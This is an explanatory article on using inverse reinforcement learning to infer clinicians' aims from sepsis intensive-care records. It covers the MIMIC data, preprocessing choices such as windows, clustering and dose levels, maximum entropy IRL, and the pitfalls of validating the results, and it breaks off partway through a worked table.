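# Inferring what clinicians aim for in sepsis care: inverse reinforcement learning on treatment records, and how its results are checked

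## Sepsis treatment as a series of decisions, and the idea of inferring its goal

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues (2026), in the international treatment guidelines *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, estimate that it causes about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Many of these patients need intensive care, where clinicians adjust treatment repeatedly over hours or days and hospitals record each adjustment in detail. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use such records to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each patient state, or to each state and treatment, according to how desirable it is. Researchers look for a reward function under which the clinicians' recorded choices would be good ones, in the hope of learning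 something about what the clinicians were trying to achieve.

### The treatments and the measurements

Most of this work concerns the low blood pressure that comes with sepsis. Blood vessels widen and leak, so pressure falls and organs get too little blood. Clinicians raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, usually salt solutions called crystalloids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. To check whether treatment is working, they watch mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and lactate, a product of metabolism that tends to build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, use both to identify septic shock, the most dangerous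 form of sepsis. A patient in septic shock needs vasopressors to keep MAP at 65 mm Hg or above and has lactate above 2 mmol/L despite adequate fluids. More than 40% of such patients die in hospital.

The other common measure is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades, so a higher total means worse organ failure. In a patient with an infection, Singer and colleagues take a rise of two points or more as the sign of sepsis, and they associate it with a risk of dying in hospital of over 10%. In the cardiovascular part of the score, a MAP below 70 scores 1 point, but a patient on more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute scores 4, whatever the pressure. Part of SOFA therefore measures what the clinician did, which makes it awkward to build a reward from the score. Intensive-care researchers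 proposed an updated score, SOFA-2, in 2025. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, it separates patients who die from patients who survive only slightly better than the original did (0.79 against 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Sepsis guidelines give firm numbers for initial treatment but largely leave later fluid and vasopressor doses to clinicians. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's (SCCM) *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) start with at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70 kg adult. They set an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg, or 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 and over. If the organs still get too little blood after the first fluids, SCCM suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive fluid resuscitation strategy", depending on factors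 such as heart failure and whether a monitored bed is free. The panel rated its certainty on this point as low and noted that fluid volumes varied widely across the supporting trials. Two competent clinicians could therefore treat the same patient differently, one giving another litre of fluid and the other starting norepinephrine. Because the guidelines leave room for such choices, treatment records can show more than whether clinicians followed them.

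### The records

Much of the research uses data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes de-identified data on 38,597 adults treated in its intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, across 53,423 stays. The database records vital signs about once an hour, and has an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results per hospital admission. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 2008 to 2022, and the current version, 3.1, holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. Because the two databases share a hospital and several years, finding the same result in both is only weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

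Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) warn in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that routine clinical data are often sporadic and noisy, because staff put patient care ahead of data collection. They also deliberately left the MIMIC-IV data uncleaned to keep them realistic, so implausible values may remain. More important for IRL, the infusion tables give drugs, amounts and times, while the reasons for a dose, if anyone wrote them down, are in free text. MIMIC-III includes progress notes by care providers, while the notes released with MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries and radiology reports.

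### One patient as a decision problem

Suppose clinicians review a patient's vasopressor dose every four hours. The state summarizes the patient at one review. This example has only two states, low pressure (MAP below 65) and adequate pressure. The action is the treatment decision, here either to hold the dose or to raise it. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. If a patient starts low, gets a higher dose, recovers and stays on that dose, the trajectory is low, raise, adequate, hold, adequate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One simple policy is to always raise the dose when pressure is low and always hold it when pressure is adequate.

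Now add a reward of 1 for every review that finds the pressure adequate and 0 for every review that finds it low. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory above earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71. The value of a policy, starting from some state, is the average of this discounted sum over all the futures the policy could lead to:

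V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Calculating that average requires a transition model, which gives the estimated probability of each next state given the present state and treatment. Suppose that raising the dose restores the pressure by the next review 80% of the time, that holding it does so 30% of the time, and that pressure stays adequate once restored. Adequate pressure then has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. For a patient with low pressure, the value V of the policy of raising satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.8. The same calculation for holding gives about 7.3, so raising is the better policy.

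Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, use the standard term "Markov decision process" for these same ingredients in hospital data. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and treatment are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history. Riachi and colleagues do not find this restrictive, since one can always add more history to the state. This is true in principle but much harder to do with hospital records.

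IRL reverses the exercise. The analyst doesn't know the reward and has only trajectories in which clinicians raised the dose whenever pressure was low. These records rule out some rewards, but more than one still fits. A reward of 1 for adequate pressure would explain the clinicians' choices, and so would a reward that also subtracts a penalty for each dose increase, as long as the penalty is below about 1.2, because raising the dose is then still better than holding it.

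### Reinforcement learning, imitation learning and IRL

Three methods work on the same kind of records, and it helps to keep their inputs and outputs apart.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | States, treatments, what happened next, and a reward function that somebody has chosen | A policy meant to earn as much of that reward as possible |
| Imitation learning | States and the treatments clinicians chose | A policy that copies the clinicians |
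| Inverse reinforcement learning | States, the treatments clinicians chose, usually a transition model, and an assumption about how decisions follow from rewards | A reward function |

Reinforcement learning has had its best-known successes in games and simulated robotics, where a program can try actions and observe the results. A program can't be allowed to experiment with doses on septic patients, so the medical version works in the batch setting, where it learns from a fixed set of records with no simulator and no new trials. One known danger is that the program overestimates how well a treatment would work in situations where it rarely appears in the records.

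Action matching is the usual measure of how well a model reproduces clinicians' choices. The analyst sorts doses into bins and sets aside some decisions that the model has not learned from. Action matching is the share of these held-out decisions in which the model's top-ranked treatment falls in the same bin as the clinician's. If the two agree on 620 of 1,000 decisions, action matching is 62%. The calculation is direct for imitation learning. For IRL, the analyst must first work out which treatments are best under the inferred reward, because a reward function is not itself a prediction. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline. If clinicians leave the dose unchanged at 70% of reviews, a rule that never changes the dose scores 70% without using any information about the patient.

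Imitation learning can predict the next dose without inferring a reward, but one reason to infer one is that it may still apply when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), argue that even a slight change in how the environment behaves can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function carries over. For example, a table of doses copied from one hospital is of little use when a new vasopressor arrives. A rule for how bad low blood pressure is compared with high lactate could still help to choose a dose, assuming it is the right rule.

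### Where IRL came from

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave an early formal treatment of the problem of extracting a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour is optimal. Two of their three algorithms need the expert's complete policy, while the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to what a hospital has. They recognised that a large set of reward functions would fit the same behaviour, and suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

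*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) relaxed the assumption that the expert acts optimally. The expert tries to maximise some reward "without necessarily succeeding", which seems much closer to how clinicians work in intensive care. The main example was driving, which most people can do, though few could state exactly how they weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a sum of known features of the state, each multiplied by an unknown weight. For sepsis, the features might be "MAP below 65" and "lactate above 2".

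Under this assumption, the value of a policy is a weighted sum of feature averages. Each average measures how often a feature occurs along a trajectory, discounted as before and averaged over trajectories. A new policy with nearly the same averages as the expert must therefore have nearly the same total reward, whatever the true weights are, so long as they are not too large. Using this result, the algorithm picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no choice of weights leaves the expert more than a small margin ahead.

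Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, and they state that the procedure "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". That hardly matters to somebody building a self-driving car, but somebody who wants to know what clinicians care about needs the reward function itself.

### What people want the reward for

Ng and Russell named both these purposes in 2000: acquiring skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir drew the same distinction in 2007, when they proposed inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

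In medicine, the descriptive use treats the inferred reward as a finding about clinicians. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, cite work on weaning patients from ventilators in which Yu, Liu and Zhao concluded from the inferred weights that clinicians gave more importance to a patient's physiological stability than to oxygenation. The other use feeds the reward to a reinforcement learning program, which then recommends treatments. Researchers have often written the reward for such programs by hand, for example +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. An inferred reward is meant to be closer to what clinicians aim for.

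Chadi and Mousannif find that most healthcare studies that use IRL treat it as a step toward building a recommender. They think it would often be safer to stop at the reward, because treatment policies are hard to test on old records. That seems right, but they also write that the reward extracts "essential variables to consider and recommend for clinicians", which shifts from describing what clinicians do to advising them what to do. This shift is easy to make because the same inferred reward can serve as evidence for quite different claims.

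### Three claims about an inferred reward

Suppose an algorithm returns a reward with a steep penalty for MAP below 65 and a milder one for high lactate. Somebody might then claim that:

- the reward predicts what clinicians do;
- the reward matches what clinicians say they aim for;
- the reward would be good to pursue.

Of the items in the list, action matching tests only prediction. A reward can predict well for reasons no clinician would recognise as an aim. If doses mostly stay the same from one review to the next, a reward with a bonus for leaving the dose unchanged will score well. That bonus might reflect caution, standing orders or a busy shift.

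Checking a reward against stated aims requires a source outside the treatment records, such as interviews or written guidelines. A penalty that starts at a MAP of 65 agrees with SCCM's general target. But a guideline is what an expert panel thinks clinicians should aim for, which may differ from what the staff on a Boston ward were aiming for in 2005. The target also depends on age. SCCM now suggests a MAP of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and over, and the median age of adults in MIMIC-III was 65.8.

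Whether a reward is good to pursue depends on how pursuing it affects patients, and clinicians can sincerely pursue the wrong aim. For example, SCCM advises against continuing fluids until lactate is normal, even though normal lactate seems like an obvious goal. It also warns that giving too much or too little fluid can cause harm.

A reasonable-sounding goal can also produce a bad treatment policy when a program optimises it. Riachi and colleagues recount that Raghu and colleagues wrote a sepsis reward penalising high and rising SOFA scores, and the resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues explained that clinicians in the records treated severe sepsis aggressively, and those patients had high SOFA scores because they were so ill. Heavy treatment was therefore associated with low reward. The records included no severely ill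 patients who went untreated, so the program could not learn that leaving them untreated might be worse.

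## Turning intensive-care records into states, treatments and time steps

The two-state example needed a list of states, a list of treatments and a transition model. A hospital database contains none of these, so analysts have to build them from charted measurements, laboratory results and infusion records. Most follow a procedure from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), designed for the "AI Clinician", a program that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses. The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, but IRL needs the same states, treatments and transitions. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) later turned the procedure into a benchmark, a small model of sepsis care that researchers can download to compare algorithms.

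### Choosing the patients

Komorowski and colleagues looked in MIMIC-III for adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff took a sample for culture at most 24 hours after giving antibiotics, or gave antibiotics at most 72 hours after taking the sample. They treated the earlier event as the onset of sepsis. The criteria also require a patient's SOFA score to rise by at least 2 points. The researchers assumed that everybody had started from zero, so any score of at least 2 met this requirement. A patient with long-standing kidney disease, as 18% of the cohort had, could therefore meet it without new organ damage.

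This left 17,083 admissions, and 18.9% of these patients died within 90 days. Only 35% received a vasopressor during the period studied, so most patients have a recorded vasopressor dose of zero at every time step.

The researchers also removed patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because those clinicians were no longer aiming for survival. They identified these patients indirectly, as those who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data, and died within 24 hours. Removing them makes sense for a program meant to improve survival, but it is a problem for IRL. Clinicians who withdraw treatment may be aiming for comfort, and an analyst who deletes their decisions won't find that aim in the inferred reward.

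Small differences in these rules produce quite different cohorts. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list earlier studies that drew between 5,400 and 20,900 cases from MIMIC-III. Subramanian and Killian, in *mimic sepsis*, rewrote the AI Clinician's cohort code in Python and fixed many bugs. They warn that the number of patients depends on the version of MIMIC-III.

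### Cutting time into windows

Komorowski and colleagues kept data from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it and divided them into four-hour windows, at most 18 per patient. When a window held several readings of a variable, they averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as with urine output. They defined treatment by the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each window.

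Suppose a patient's hourly MAP readings in one four-hour window are 72, 70, 58 and 60. After the third reading, the clinician gives 500 mL of fluid and starts norepinephrine, which reaches 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The window is recorded as an average MAP of 65, 500 mL of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.20. The average equals the guideline target, although half of the readings were well below it. It also doesn't show the trend, since a patient who recovers from 58 and 60 to 70 and 72 has the same average.

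The order of events is also lost, so the analyst has to decide which measurements to pair with which treatment. Pairing the treatment with the average from the same window includes the reading of 60, which the clinician saw only after acting. An IRL algorithm would then treat an effect of the norepinephrine as part of the reason for giving it. Pairing the treatment with the previous window avoids this but leaves the drop that prompted the norepinephrine out of the state.

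*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows the second problem in a diabetes simulator. In the original data, insulin rises sharply after a meal. Averaging the data into two-hour windows makes insulin appear to rise before the meal. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) more carefully ended the window at the moment of treatment and moved later measurements to the next one. They note that few reinforcement learning researchers do this.

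Laboratory results raise a similar difficulty. The database dates them by when staff took the sample, but the clinician may not have received the result until hours later. Komorowski and colleagues tested this in a second database by delaying the slower tests by four hours, and the estimated value of their policy hardly changed. That gives some reassurance about the policy, but it doesn't show whether clinicians knew a result when they chose a dose, which matters more when explaining their choice.

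### Filling gaps and putting measurements on one scale

Many windows lack a lactate result or a reading of some other variable. Komorowski and colleagues carried the last value forward, up to a time limit that differed by variable. They filled the remaining gaps with values from similar records, because their clustering method needs complete data.

Carrying the last measurement forward makes a lactate of 2.4 from six hours ago look the same as a new one. This can lose useful information, because a clinician may repeat the test when the patient looks worse, or leave it when the patient seems stable. In *Missingness as Stability*, Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019) criticise researchers for carrying values forward without keeping track of which ones they filled in. In a new clinical dataset, they obtained policies with consistently better estimated performance when the state included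 information about missing values.

The values filled in for missing data are hard to reproduce too. Subramanian and Killian replaced the AI Clinician's original method for filling gaps with a nearest-neighbour method because they found the original not reproducible. Two teams can therefore start from the same patients and have different values going into the next step.

The next step compares patients by distance, so without rescaling, a platelet count in the hundreds would outweigh a lactate of 2 or 3. Komorowski and colleagues capped implausible values, then standardised most variables by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They took logarithms of skewed variables first, so that a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 2 to 4. Standardising gives these variables equal weight, whether or not clinicians consider them equally important.

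### Grouping patients into clusters

Each window is now a list of 48 numbers, including vital signs, laboratory values, age, fluid balance and the drugs received. Komorowski and colleagues reduced these lists to 750 states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with k points, called centres, and assigns every window to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The aim is to make the total squared distance between windows and their centres small:

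Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the list of numbers for window i and μ(i) is the centre nearest to it. The researchers chose 750 with the help of statistical criteria that penalise extra clusters, and avoided going above 1,000 because many states would then have contained very few windows.

K-means doesn't account for which differences matter to a clinician. If one standard deviation of MAP is 15 mmHg, patients at 60 and 68 are about half a standard deviation apart, which adds roughly 0.3 to their squared distance. The squared distance between two randomly chosen windows averages about 2 per standardised variable, or more than 80 in total. The difference between 60 and 68 crosses the treatment target, yet it can have almost no influence on the clustering. If the two patients are in the same cluster, any reward defined on clusters must be the same for both.

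Because each window enters the clustering separately, the state also leaves out trends from one window to the next. It keeps some treatment history through the fluid and drug variables, but not the sequence of doses. Komorowski and colleagues checked the Markov assumption by testing whether the chance of leaving a state stays constant however long the patient has been in it, and found that it did for virtually all states. This test covers only how long patients stay in a state, so it would not show whether patients who reached the same state through different earlier states, or after different doses, fare differently afterwards.

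The result also depends on where the centres start. Komorowski and colleagues clustered the data 500 times and kept the model with the best guaranteed performance. When they held the AI Clinician's policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' policy under 500 clusterings, the AI Clinician was clearly better in 66.4% of them, meaning that the confidence intervals did not overlap. Choudhary and colleagues found less variation. They built 30 versions of their benchmark from different random starts and published a single fixed version because the overall properties were similar. A given patient might still not land in a comparable cluster each time.

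### Sorting doses into levels

Treatments need the same simplification. Komorowski and colleagues converted doses of five vasopressors to equivalent doses of norepinephrine and combined crystalloids, other fluids and blood products into one adjusted volume. For both vasopressors and fluids, they made zero its own level and divided the remaining doses into four equal-sized groups.

| Level | Fluid in four hours (mL) | Highest vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min) |
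|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 2 | 50 to 180 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 3 | 180 to 530 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| 4 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

Five fluid levels times five vasopressor levels make 25 possible treatments. The treatment of the patient who received 500 mL of fluid and 0.20 of norepinephrine is coded as fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2.

These levels hide decisions that matter at the bedside. A clinician who raises norepinephrine from 0.25 to 0.40 appears to have changed nothing. The top fluid level covers both 600 mL and the guidelines' initial two litres, so action matching would count a recommendation of 600 mL as agreeing with a clinician who gave two litres. The levels also don't show whether the fluid ran in over ten minutes or four hours, or which vasopressor the clinician chose. The treatments don't include antibiotics or surgery to remove the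 source of infection.

Other researchers use different dose boundaries. Sun and Tang divide fluid doses at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL per four-hour window, and their vasopressor boundaries also differ slightly. Under their scheme, the same patient has fluid level 2 and vasopressor level 3.

### Counting what happened next

With states and treatments in place, the transition model comes from counting. If C(s,a) is the number of times that patients in state s received treatment a, and C(s,a,s′) is the number of those times that the next state was s′, then

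P(s′ | s,a) = C(s,a,s′) / C(s,a)

Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark has 716 states, of which 713 are clusters of patients and three mark the end of a stay. With 25 treatments, that makes 17,900 state-treatment pairs. Each pair has 716 possible next states, so the full table of transition probabilities has 12.8 million entries. The data cover about 17,000 patients with an average of 13.27 windows each, or some 226,000 windows. If these were spread evenly, there would be fewer than 13 observations per pair from which to estimate 716 probabilities.

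In real data, clinicians use a few treatments often in any given state and most treatments rarely. Komorowski and colleagues dropped transitions seen fewer than five times. Choudhary and colleagues raised the threshold to 20 occurrences of a treatment in a state ("at least" 20 in their text, more than 20 in their formula). They call treatments that pass it admissible, and they removed clusters with no admissible treatment. Even 20 observations give only a rough estimate. For a probability of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for five observations.

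To see what the threshold does, Choudhary and colleagues built a second version with the old value of 5. The best policy in that version kept 96% of patients alive, compared with 88% for the best policy with the threshold at 20 and 77% in the data. They suspect that the policy with the 96% survival rate relied on rare treatments that preceded good outcomes by chance.

Some software requires every treatment to be available in every state, so the benchmark also needs transitions for rare state-treatment pairs. Choudhary and colleagues give each rare treatment the average of the transitions for the admissible treatments in that state. Choosing a rare treatment therefore has the same effect as picking an admissible one at random. As a result, a policy that chooses every treatment at random achieves 78% survival, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy.

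This solution is reasonable for a benchmark but risky for IRL. Suppose clinicians almost never give high vasopressor doses to mildly ill patients because the drug would harm them. In the model, the high dose has the same effects as an average of the usual treatments. Because the model leaves out the harm, an IRL algorithm can't use it to explain why clinicians avoid high doses, and may instead infer that they dislike high doses as such. An analyst can avoid the problem by restricting the choice of treatments to the benchmark's list of admissible ones.

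### Adding an end

The last step assigns each trajectory an outcome. Choudhary and colleagues add one state for survival, one for death, and a final state that patients enter after either and never leave. They assign survival or death according to whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The recorded treatment stops long before that, so a patient still in intensive care when the data end moves directly to an outcome that later care may have determined.

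Many trajectories end early because patients leave intensive care. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) examines a sepsis dataset that runs from diagnosis to 48 hours after onset, and finds that about 72% of patients lack a complete trajectory, mostly for this reason. Clinicians discharge patients who seem well enough, so short records tend to come from healthier patients. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), which still uses four-hour windows and 25 treatments, keeps only patients with at least ten windows. This gives trajectories of equal length but excludes everyone with a shorter stay.

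Choudhary and colleagues say that their benchmark "should not be used to draw conclusions that guide medical practice". One reason they give is that vasopressor doses should change gradually, but a policy that considers only the current state may recommend abrupt changes.

The software package econirl, which estimates rewards from behaviour, nonetheless uses the benchmark for IRL. Its documentation credits the benchmark to "Killian, T.W. et al." instead of Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas. A more serious problem is that its developers say IRL on these data "recovers the implicit reward function driving clinical decisions". The package generates artificial patients by drawing treatments from the estimated clinician policy and next states from the transition model. Each simulated decision depends only on the current cluster, so the data omit whatever real clinicians took from trends or the order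 of events. Such data are better suited to testing whether an IRL method works than to inferring what clinicians aim for.

### How much the choices change a learned policy

Several researchers have varied these steps and measured the effect on policies learned by reinforcement learning, but not on inferred rewards. IRL usually takes the same inputs, so there is good reason to suspect that it is sensitive to these steps too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

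Lu and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III, starting with one-hour windows and changing one design choice at a time. When they used one type of neural network to summarise each patient's history, lengthening the windows to four hours made the program recommend a vasopressor 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. With another, equally standard network, longer windows mainly made it recommend high fluid doses more often. They found no clinical or statistical reason to prefer either network. Retraining the same program from different random numbers also changed how often it recommended each vasopressor dose, although the estimated value of the policies stayed about the same.

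Leaving past doses out of the state had the clearest effect. The program then recommended a vasopressor at every time point, and its average doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 for fluids. Lu and colleagues give a plausible explanation, which is that fluids and vasopressors do cumulative harm and clinicians hold back when a patient has already had a lot. A program with no record of earlier doses can't take this into account, so it overestimates the benefit of more treatment.

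When the state includes past doses, they can also dominate a policy's decisions. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy that reached the highest possible survival rate on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, then found that it relied mostly on earlier dosing and much less on the patient's changing condition. Standard evaluation would not have revealed this. For IRL, this adds to the risk that a reward predicts well only because doses tend to stay the same.

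Sun and Tang made the most careful comparison of window lengths. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list used only four-hour windows. Sun and Tang trained policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, scaled the fluid levels to the window length, and tested every policy on data divided into windows of each length. They conclude that one- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall, but only for one of their two training methods.

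The advantage is small. On one-hour data, the estimated survival rate was 95.8% for the one-hour policy, 93.3% for the eight-hour policy and 94.1% for the clinicians, with overlapping confidence intervals. On four-hour data, the estimates for all four policies were between 94.4% and 94.9%. These estimates give more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled what the policy would have done. Few patients met that condition, so on one-hour data the effective sample size was 50 or fewer, out of roughly 2,750 patients in the test set. Sun and Tang's results are a good reason to stop treating four hours as the default, but they are too uncertain to establish a better length.

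A simulator avoids this uncertainty because researchers can run the policy and see how it does. Frost and colleagues did so with a simple navigation game and the diabetes simulator. Policies trained on data with the original, irregular timing did best, and those trained on averaged windows did worst. When the researchers estimated performance from the averaged data alone, they predicted improvements of 1.5 to 3 times for policies that did no better than the behaviour they had learned from. Diabetes treatment differs from sepsis treatment, and Frost and colleagues caution that records with many more variables may suffer less from averaging. They recommend keeping the real intervals between decisions and using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the model in which steps can differ in length.

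## Giving each cluster of patients its own reward

The most direct way to define a reward over clusters is to give each cluster its own number. An algorithm then searches for the numbers that make the clinicians' recorded treatments most likely. A standard choice is maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to learn how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes.

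They wanted an alternative to methods that look for a reward under which the expert clearly beats every other policy. Such a reward may not exist if the expert sometimes makes mistakes or if the model includes only part of what the expert responds to, both of which are likely in intensive care.

### How maximum entropy IRL works

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues require the model to reproduce the expert's average feature counts, such as the number of reviews at which a patient's pressure is adequate. Many patterns of behaviour have the same averages, so they need a rule for choosing one. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the counts, because it adds no preferences that the counts don't require. When every action has one certain result, this gives

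P(trajectory) = exp(R) / Z

where R is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the two-state example, with a reward of 1 for adequate pressure and no discounting, a patient who goes from low to adequate and stays there earns 2 over three reviews, while one who recovers only at the third review earns 1. The first trajectory is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the second. Worse trajectories remain possible, so one odd decision doesn't rule out a reward.

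To find the rewards, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

1. It works backward from the end of the trajectories to calculate the probability of each treatment in each state.
2. It works forward from the patients' starting states to calculate how often each state should occur.
3. It compares these expected counts with the records and adjusts the rewards.

The adjustment follows the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood of the records rises fastest:

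gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If patients have adequate pressure at an average of 1.6 of three reviews and the model predicts 1.3, the gradient is +0.3, so the algorithm raises the reward for adequate pressure. It stops adjusting the reward when the two averages match.

Sepsis treatments have uncertain results. For such cases, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities, on the assumption that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting model can favour reckless gambles. Suppose a treatment leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth −100. Its average value is −49.5, but the 2008 formula values it at log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 0.31. The formula treats the decision-maker as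 able to choose the good outcome, and subtracts only log 2 from that outcome's value. If clinicians are cautious, the algorithm has to account for their caution in some other way, which will distort the inferred reward.

A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this by averaging over what might happen next. It gives each treatment a value Q and each state a value V:

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

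V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

The first sum is over possible next states and the second is over treatments. The probability of choosing treatment a in state s is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so a treatment whose Q is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

This model doesn't explain why choices vary. Gleave and Toyer treat the variation as random mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that Rust, working in economics, reached essentially the same formula in 1987 by assuming that people always choose their best option but respond to things the analyst can't see. Both assumptions give the same treatment probabilities, so the model's fit can't show which is right. The difference matters a great deal when a clinician departs from the usual treatment, because the departure could be a random mistake or a response to something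 the analyst can't see.

### Why rare clusters get unstable rewards

The Pittsburgh road network had more than 300,000 road segments, but Ziebart and colleagues described them with only 22 features, such as road type, speed and the kind of turn. So what the algorithm learned about hard left turns at one junction applied at every other junction. Its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

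Giving every cluster its own reward means making every cluster its own feature. The feature counts are then just visits, and the gradient for each cluster is

observed visits − expected visits

A cluster therefore gains reward when patients reach it more often than the model predicts, however common it is. The model also doesn't share information between clusters, so two clusters with average MAPs of 58 and 60 and otherwise similar patients could get opposite rewards.

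When each cluster has its own reward, the estimate for a rare cluster is sensitive to a few visits. Suppose a treatment decision sends each patient to cluster A or cluster B, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward). The best-fitting rewards then differ by the logarithm of the ratio of visits. With 1,000 visits to A and 5 to B, B's reward is 5.3 lower than A's. Three more visits to B would shrink the gap to 4.8, while three more to A would widen it by only 0.003. If nobody had visited B, its best-fitting reward would be minus infinity.

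Stopping the algorithm early prevents such extremes, but the reward of a rarely visited cluster then mostly reflects the starting guess. For example, a cluster might have 12 visits among 6,000 patients, or 0.002 per patient, when the model expects 0.004. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step at first lowers the cluster's reward by 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004, so 100 steps would lower it by at most about 0.04. One remedy is to penalise large weights, more heavily for features with uncertain counts. Ziebart and colleagues note that their optimiser, which updates the weights by multiplication, has a similar effect.

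Transitions are poorly estimated for rare clusters, which also makes the expected visits unreliable. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) describes a version of this problem in theory, where more trajectories are needed to guarantee an accurate result as the rarest visited state becomes rarer. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2021) found that a reinforcement learning policy for sepsis favoured high vasopressor doses, and they suspected that small samples might be a cause.

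Finer clusters might describe patients better, but they spread the same hospital records more thinly. Some experiments do favour finer divisions. In *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), dividing a simulated square into 30 × 30 cells instead of 10 × 10 cut the average error of the inferred reward from 0.156 to 0.080. But the algorithm in that experiment received the expert's policy for every cell, apart from added noise in a few, so the finer grid gave it more information, which dividing the same hospital records into finer clusters does not do.

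### Merging patients whom clinicians treat differently

Using fewer clusters makes the counts more reliable but puts different patients together. Consider a group of patients with the same low blood pressure, some with high lactate and some with normal lactate. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume a one-step model in which the reward belongs to the treatment and nothing afterwards counts. If choice probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), the preference for treating is

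r(treat) − r(don't treat) = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients treated.

| Patients in the cluster | Share treated | Inferred preference for treating |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate only | 90% | +2.20 |
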